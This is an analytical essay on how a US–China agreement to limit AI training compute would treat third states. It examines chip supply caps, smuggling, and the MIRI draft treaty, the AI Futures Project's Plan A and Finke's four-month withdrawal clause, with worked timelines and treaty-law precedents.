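Limited electricity would slow this down. At Abu Dhabi's ratio of chips to power, 2.56 million H100-equivalents need about 2 gigawatts, as much as all of Europe's AI data centres were due to have at the end of 2026. Manufacturers would also cut production once their warehouses filled. So the first year's diversion would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom, but stored chips could be used later, when new power stations opened.

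To prevent this, the parties could buy the surplus, but 25.6 million H100-equivalents would cost about $510 billion at two-thirds of Abu Dhabi's unit cost. Limiting production would be cheaper, though TSMC and the South Korean memory makers would lose sales under an agreement that their governments had not signed.

The agreement could also copy the formula that Washington already uses for China, which caps exports at a fixed share of domestic sales. In the example, third states normally buy one chip for every four that the parties buy. If the agreement fixed that ratio and the parties cut their purchases to 5 million chips, suppliers could sell third states at most 1.25 million, down from 6.4 million. The limit would tighten automatically as the parties bought less. It would also mean that a decision made in Washington and Beijing could keep India or France from growing.

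If the parties froze only their models' capability and kept buying chips to serve customers, they would release few chips onto the market, so the problem arises mainly with caps on compute.

### Objections to a supply limit

Countries refused chips would resent a joint limit. The 2025 framework drew complaints even though it came from one government and never took effect, and a limit set by the two largest AI powers together would look more like a cartel. A joint limit would at least stop buyers from taking the same order to the other supplier. Whether they accepted it would depend largely on what the two powers offered in return, as acceptance of the Montreal Protocol depended on its fund. Without an offer, the excluded governments would have more reason to help one another get chips or to make their own.

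Smugglers already evade American controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. But a secret frontier program in a third state would be a much larger undertaking than filling gaps in an existing industry. It would need about 168,000 Blackwell Ultra chips to reach 420,000 H100-equivalents. These would fill more than 2,300 cabinets of 72 chips each and need about 330 megawatts to run in one place. That power supply would be hard to hide, even if smugglers managed to hide the shipments. A registry like Belfield's would also show which chips had disappeared, though only for those sold after it began.

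A long embargo encourages countries to develop their own chips. In China, American restrictions helped turn Huawei into a competitor. But Huawei had a huge home market and state support, and its output is still far below Nvidia's. Few third states could follow it within ten years. A freeze might help those that tried, because the frontier would stop advancing. A factory whose chips were a tenth as fast as an H100 would need to make 4.2 million of them to support a 90-day run. That would be slow and expensive, but possible over several years under a freeze.

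The hardest objection to answer is that controlling supply does little about chips already delivered. The November rule covers later changes of use, so an owner who starts renting chips to a Chinese company may need a licence even if the original sale was legal. The rule is effective against companies that want to keep buying American products, but it would not stop a government that had decided to use its chips for a forbidden run. Security features in new chips could let suppliers check the chips' location or disable them, but most chips now in use lack such features.

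Suppliers could also rent computing time to third states instead of selling them chips, as Huawei has begun to do with the Ascend 950. They could then withdraw access at short notice. Governments that want AI under their own control would dislike this, and they would have good reason to buy as many chips as they could before the policy began.

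## What drafted AI agreements say about states that stay out

Washington and Beijing have not published a draft agreement to limit AI, but several researchers have. Three of their proposals differ widely in how they treat states that stay out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would deny these states chips and, as a last resort, let members attack their data centres. AI Futures Project would bring outsiders into the deal and have some of them host the superpowers' machines. Finke would let members leave the agreement if an outsider came close to overtaking them.

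### A coalition that two countries govern

The institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most complete, with fifteen treaty articles and notes on each. It has no end date because Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like present methods could wipe out humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also restricts research into better training methods, because the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year.

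The upper limit on training operations is about 1/1,300 of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. Developers in third states have already passed it. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and the chips reportedly allocated to Sarvam in India could perform 26 times as many. Because existing models would stay in use, the United States and China would keep the best ones, and any other country that joined would give up its chance of matching them.

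Scher and colleagues reject a deal that binds only the US and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they expect the next closest actor to catch up, "likely in a couple of years". They support this second estimate with a comparison of models by country from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but do not calculate it. It is near the fast end of the 29 to 77 months that the extension of Gan's model gave for a state a year and a half behind.

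The draft agreement is meant to include every state, but the United States and China would initially govern it alone through an Executive Council. The council would set policy, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the system. It would act only by consensus, and each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other member states could attend a review conference every three years. They could also propose amendments, but the council could ignore these, and any amendment it agreed to would take effect for all members.

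The articles contain no separate procedure for adding a council seat. A new seat would presumably need an amendment, which Washington or Beijing could block. Scher and colleagues think powerful states, or those with particular leverage over AI, might get seats, but they leave the choice to negotiation. They want to keep the council small because each additional member makes the agreement harder to change. For example, if the Netherlands demanded a seat in return for its help with ASML, it would gain a veto over every later inspection.

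Ordinary members would have to accept considerable supervision from the two governments. An Indian company planning a run of more than 10^22 operations, about a week of computing on 16 H100s, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. Members could sell each other chip-making machines only with the council's consent, so Beijing could stop ASML from supplying an American factory. India refused a permanently lower rank in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would probably object to this one too, even though it could in theory change.

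Scher and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside Beijing. Most governments do not count Taiwan as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could similarly follow the principles of an AI treaty and admit inspectors under a separate agreement. The draft does not offer this option to other states.

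### Chips, sanctions and force

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed out. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Taken literally, this covers smartphone processors, so the penalty would go far beyond the chip restrictions the United States and China could impose today. Outsiders could still rent monitored computers in member countries, although the notes mention banning that as well.

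The penalties are meant to make membership attractive, but the authors rely mainly on persuasion. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the draft cites, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to sign and help enforce a ban. It points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But the example also supports the opposite view, since North Korea built those weapons despite a treaty and years of sanctions. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to give up AI.

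If a state outside the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues tried to build superintelligence, Article XII would let members impose trade restrictions and visa bans, freeze assets, and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member taking it must explain publicly what would lead it to stop. The member may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government. Scher and colleagues are this specific because they think that the agreement depends on deterrence and that clear terms make misuse less likely.

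Members would need fairly little evidence to attack, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A one-gigawatt site with 1.3 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in 32 minutes. Nobody could detect such a run and stop it in time, so members would have to act against the site before its owner had trained anything.

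A single member may decide to attack, and the council reviews the action only afterwards, by consensus. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it could therefore block any finding of fault. Members promise not to treat a justified action as aggression, but that promise does not bind the country under attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where an armed attack has occurred, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack.

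The threat is also much less credible against some third states than others. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear program and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas India, France and Britain do. The draft has no separate rule for nuclear-armed states, even though a strike on a data centre in one of them could start a nuclear war.

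A member could not leave the agreement to race an outsider either. It would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters in that time. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it resumed development. The draft is based on the view that nobody can control superintelligence, so a second dangerous program would be no defence against the first. But a government that mainly feared losing its military lead would be reluctant to sign.

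### How Plan A would bring in other countries

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies would keep improving AI at a controlled pace until 2035, then pause for five years.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a deal that would begin with the United States and China. It would eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. This would bring in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and presumably the Emirates and India if their programs grew large enough. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global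 regulator above them, and could check what the others were doing.

Plan A offers these countries more than Scher and colleagues' proposal does. Frontier developers would have to publish their training methods, and companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the plan, developers would also have to give outsiders access to their models. A country that joined would get much of what it might otherwise have tried to develop alone.

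But anyone could read the published methods, including governments that had refused to join. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find and publish a far more efficient method, and that restrictions on large data centres would then no longer be enough. The commenter wanted to limit the spread of technical knowledge instead. That would slow third states, but the commenter admitted that American secrecy would encourage other governments to invest more in their own research. A project member replied that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though the project might accept them with enough political support.

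Plan A also depends on no outsider getting ahead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible until 2035, while the open projects are still advancing. During the pause they stop advancing, and an outsider with their published methods would only have to surpass a fixed level of capability.

### What the hosts would have to accept

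Plan A would deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other. If the deal broke down, the United States and China would each destroy the AI chips the other had added since signing it. Rodriguez and Cox describe two ways to arrange this. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. In their example, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

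Scher and colleagues also considered both ideas in their notes: joint switches, and sites in third countries where others could confiscate or destroy the equipment. They left them out to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum.

A host would have to provide land and power for some of the most valuable machines in the world, and then stand aside if a foreign government decided to bomb them. Mongolia's power stations had a total capacity of well under 2 gigawatts in the early 2020s, so even one large American campus would need a new power supply. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so every shipment of American chips would have to pass over or through one of them. Canada would have to let its closest ally attack Chinese property on Canadian soil.

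The hosts would also gain leverage because, as in Abu Dhabi, they could seize the machines or threaten to cut off their power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states. He also disputes its claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU would all bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. Switches on the chips would remove the need for hosts, but each government would have to trust that its rival could not use them by accident or for an unrelated purpose.

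This threat does little to deter a state outside the deal. Destroying American and Chinese chips would not harm a third state's program, and would increase its share of the chips that remained. Such a state might even hope the deal would collapse. Rodriguez and Cox's summary also applies the threat only to compute added after the deal, so the Abu Dhabi cluster would be exempt if it were finished before 2029.

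### Who would vote

Under Plan A, members would discuss worrying research and perhaps agree to ban it. In the scenario, American regulators in 2031 want to ban a Chinese company's method for letting AI systems learn on the job, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents eventually settle the dispute by telephone after threats on both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, quotes a passage saying that the general result is a ban on whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

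The critic objects that Plan A has no real procedure for settling disputes. Agreements normally narrow what countries can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules were meant to do. Plan A would instead leave the United States and China to settle every dispute by pressuring each other, and each can cripple the other's economy. The critic doubts that this gap is accidental, because any rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China. Neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

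Votes under a US–China AI agreement would be difficult to allocate. If the United States and China each had 45 percent of the votes and other countries shared the remaining 10 percent, those countries could decide every dispute between the two, and China would expect most of them to side with the United States. If votes were instead proportional to compute, and the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, China 5 million and all the others 1 million, the United States would win every vote by itself.

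One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice. The author argued that even a deal with relatively little structure would be better than the present situation, and said the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that the missing rules would discourage governments from signing, because they would be exposing their economies to a rival and signs that AI was getting out of control would be much less clear than a missile launch on a radar screen.

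The author is probably right that open research and regular bargaining would be better than an uncontrolled race. But the reply does not make clear what a country like India or the Netherlands would be joining. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that whoever carries out such a plan could drop the parts that protect everyone else. For instance, the United States and China could keep the inspections but stop sharing the benefits. Without a guaranteed vote, smaller members would have only their chips, machines and territory to bargain with.

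### Whether four months is long enough

Finke makes the less hopeful assumption that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with much smaller but still significant AI capabilities stay out. The agreement would then bind most of Europe but not the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, as well as South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the memory and advanced chips. It caps the size of training runs for five years. Members can leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests.

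The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider already has enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the site opened. The calculation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth, and that construction does not get faster. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

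This example tests the four-month figure. The limit is 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and both the outsider and the United States want to complete a run ten times that size. The outsider has 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the United States can use 5 million. The United States takes a month to discover the outsider's plan and another to decide to leave the agreement. Four months later, on day 180, it can start training, and it can finish on day 255, counting from the start of the outsider's effort.

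| Outsider's position | Can start training | Finishes its run | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a site in 12 months, the fastest planned time for a gigawatt | Day 365 | Day 654 | United States |
| Builds it in four months | Day 120 | Day 409 | United States |
| Already has a working site and needs 60 days to switch it to training | Day 60 | Day 349 | United States |
| Has the same working site and a secret method that needs a fifth of the operations | Day 60 | Day 118 | Outsider |

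Four months is long enough in the first three cases because the United States has far more chips. The outsider wins only in the last case, where it would finish before the notice period ended. With the twelve months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States could not start until day 425, and the outsider would win in every case except the first.

Third states are also unlikely to match the four-month building record. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) comparison of ten countries, major projects move fastest in the United States and the Emirates and slowest in Germany. Even in Abu Dhabi, the first 200 megawatts came 18 months after the land was cleared. A member watching such a site could safely wait a year before giving notice.

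The stronger objection is that four months' notice is too short for the members' own agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing could count on the other's restraint for longer than that, and either could use an outsider's half-built data centre as an excuse to leave. Finke notes that about 28 percent of notice periods in a sample of 86 treaties were shorter than four months. The Washington naval treaty required two years' notice. A possible compromise is a long notice period that drops to four months only if independent experts confirm that the outsider has the chips.

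### Can a change that everyone foresaw justify leaving?

Finke suggests that an outsider's rise could let members leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. This suggestion rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to carry out.

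The rise of a third state would probably fail the first condition, because governments already know about the planned data centres in the Gulf, India and Europe. The International Court of Justice took a strict view in 1997, when it ruled on Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's falling value and new knowledge about the environment. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses that could accommodate them.

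That reasoning creates a problem for anyone drafting an AI agreement. The parties would want to write into the treaty that the absence of a rival was an essential basis of their consent, but doing so would show that they had thought about a rival appearing. Any clause on outsiders, such as the chip embargo in Scher and colleagues' draft, would be further evidence that they had.

The condition about obligations would also be hard to meet. In a 1973 case about Icelandic fishing waters, the same court required the change to make a country's obligations essentially different from those it had accepted. If India approached the frontier, keeping training runs below the limit would become more dangerous for the United States, but it would still be exactly what the country had promised to do. American lawyers could reasonably argue that agreeing to stay level with China did not commit the United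 States to falling behind India, but that argument is untested.

Article 62 might still help after a development that the parties did not foresee. They would have expected data centres to grow, but perhaps not that a third state would discover a method needing only a hundredth of the operations, which would let it pass the frontier with a few thousand chips. Even then, except in cases of special urgency, the convention requires a country to wait at least three months after telling the others that it wants to leave. That is only a month less than under Finke's clause, and the others could dispute its grounds for leaving. The United States has also never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

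A clause on extraordinary events is a far more dependable way out. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, had one. In December 2001 President George W. Bush used it to withdraw, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The threat came from countries outside the treaty, and Bush did not have to prove that it was unforeseen. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not block it. An AI agreement with the same clause would be just as easy to leave, whether or not the outsider was really close to the frontier.

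### One data centre under all three proposals

Suppose a state outside the agreement opens a one-gigawatt data centre in the second year of a pause. Domestic companies own and use its 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run at the 2026 level in 29 days. The table shows what would happen next under each proposal.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
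| Who learns of it | Members' intelligence services, which may share what they know but don't have to | Members that watch the outsider, since only members declare their compute | Each member through its own intelligence |
| Who decides | Any member may act, and the council reviews it afterwards | Members bargain, with Washington and Beijing strongest | Each member decides whether to leave |
| What they may do | Refuse chips, impose sanctions, then sabotage, seize or bomb | Whatever they agree on | Press the outsider to sign, or give notice |
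| By when | No deadline for dealing with an outsider | No deadline | Free to train after four months |
| What remains open | How to treat a nuclear-armed state, and how to judge an attack by a council member | Voting, and what to do about a state that refuses to join | What to do if members dispute a withdrawal |

A site of this size takes at least a year to build, so it would not surprise any of the three governments or groups of governments. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Learning what the outsider was doing with the machines would be much harder. The draft's strict deadlines, such as 24 hours to admit inspectors and five days to answer a complaint, apply in practice only to members.

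Under Scher and colleagues' embargo, a state outside the agreement could have chips only if it had bought them before the agreement began, smuggled them or made them itself. If sanctions failed, the United States or China could attack that state's site, even if the other objected. The draft does not require the attacker to wait for a training run to begin.

In Plan A, the outsider's site would open in 2036, when the outsider could use six years of published research. Members would probably have far more compute by then, because the plan lets data centres keep growing. They could overtake the outsider again by ending the pause, but they would give up the extra years of safety research they had paused to gain. They could also offer the outsider membership, and the outsider would then be in a strong position to ask for a vote.

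Finke's agreement gives members the clearest timetable. If the United States gave notice eight months after construction began on a site that took a year to build, it could start a larger run on the day the site opened. If it waited until opening day, the outsider would have time for four runs at the 2026 level before the notice expired. Those runs would bring the outsider up to the frozen frontier, but a run ten times as large would take it more than nine months. Finke's cap does not restrict research, so the members would also have improved their methods in the meantime. China would presumably give notice on the same day as the United States, and the pause would end for both.
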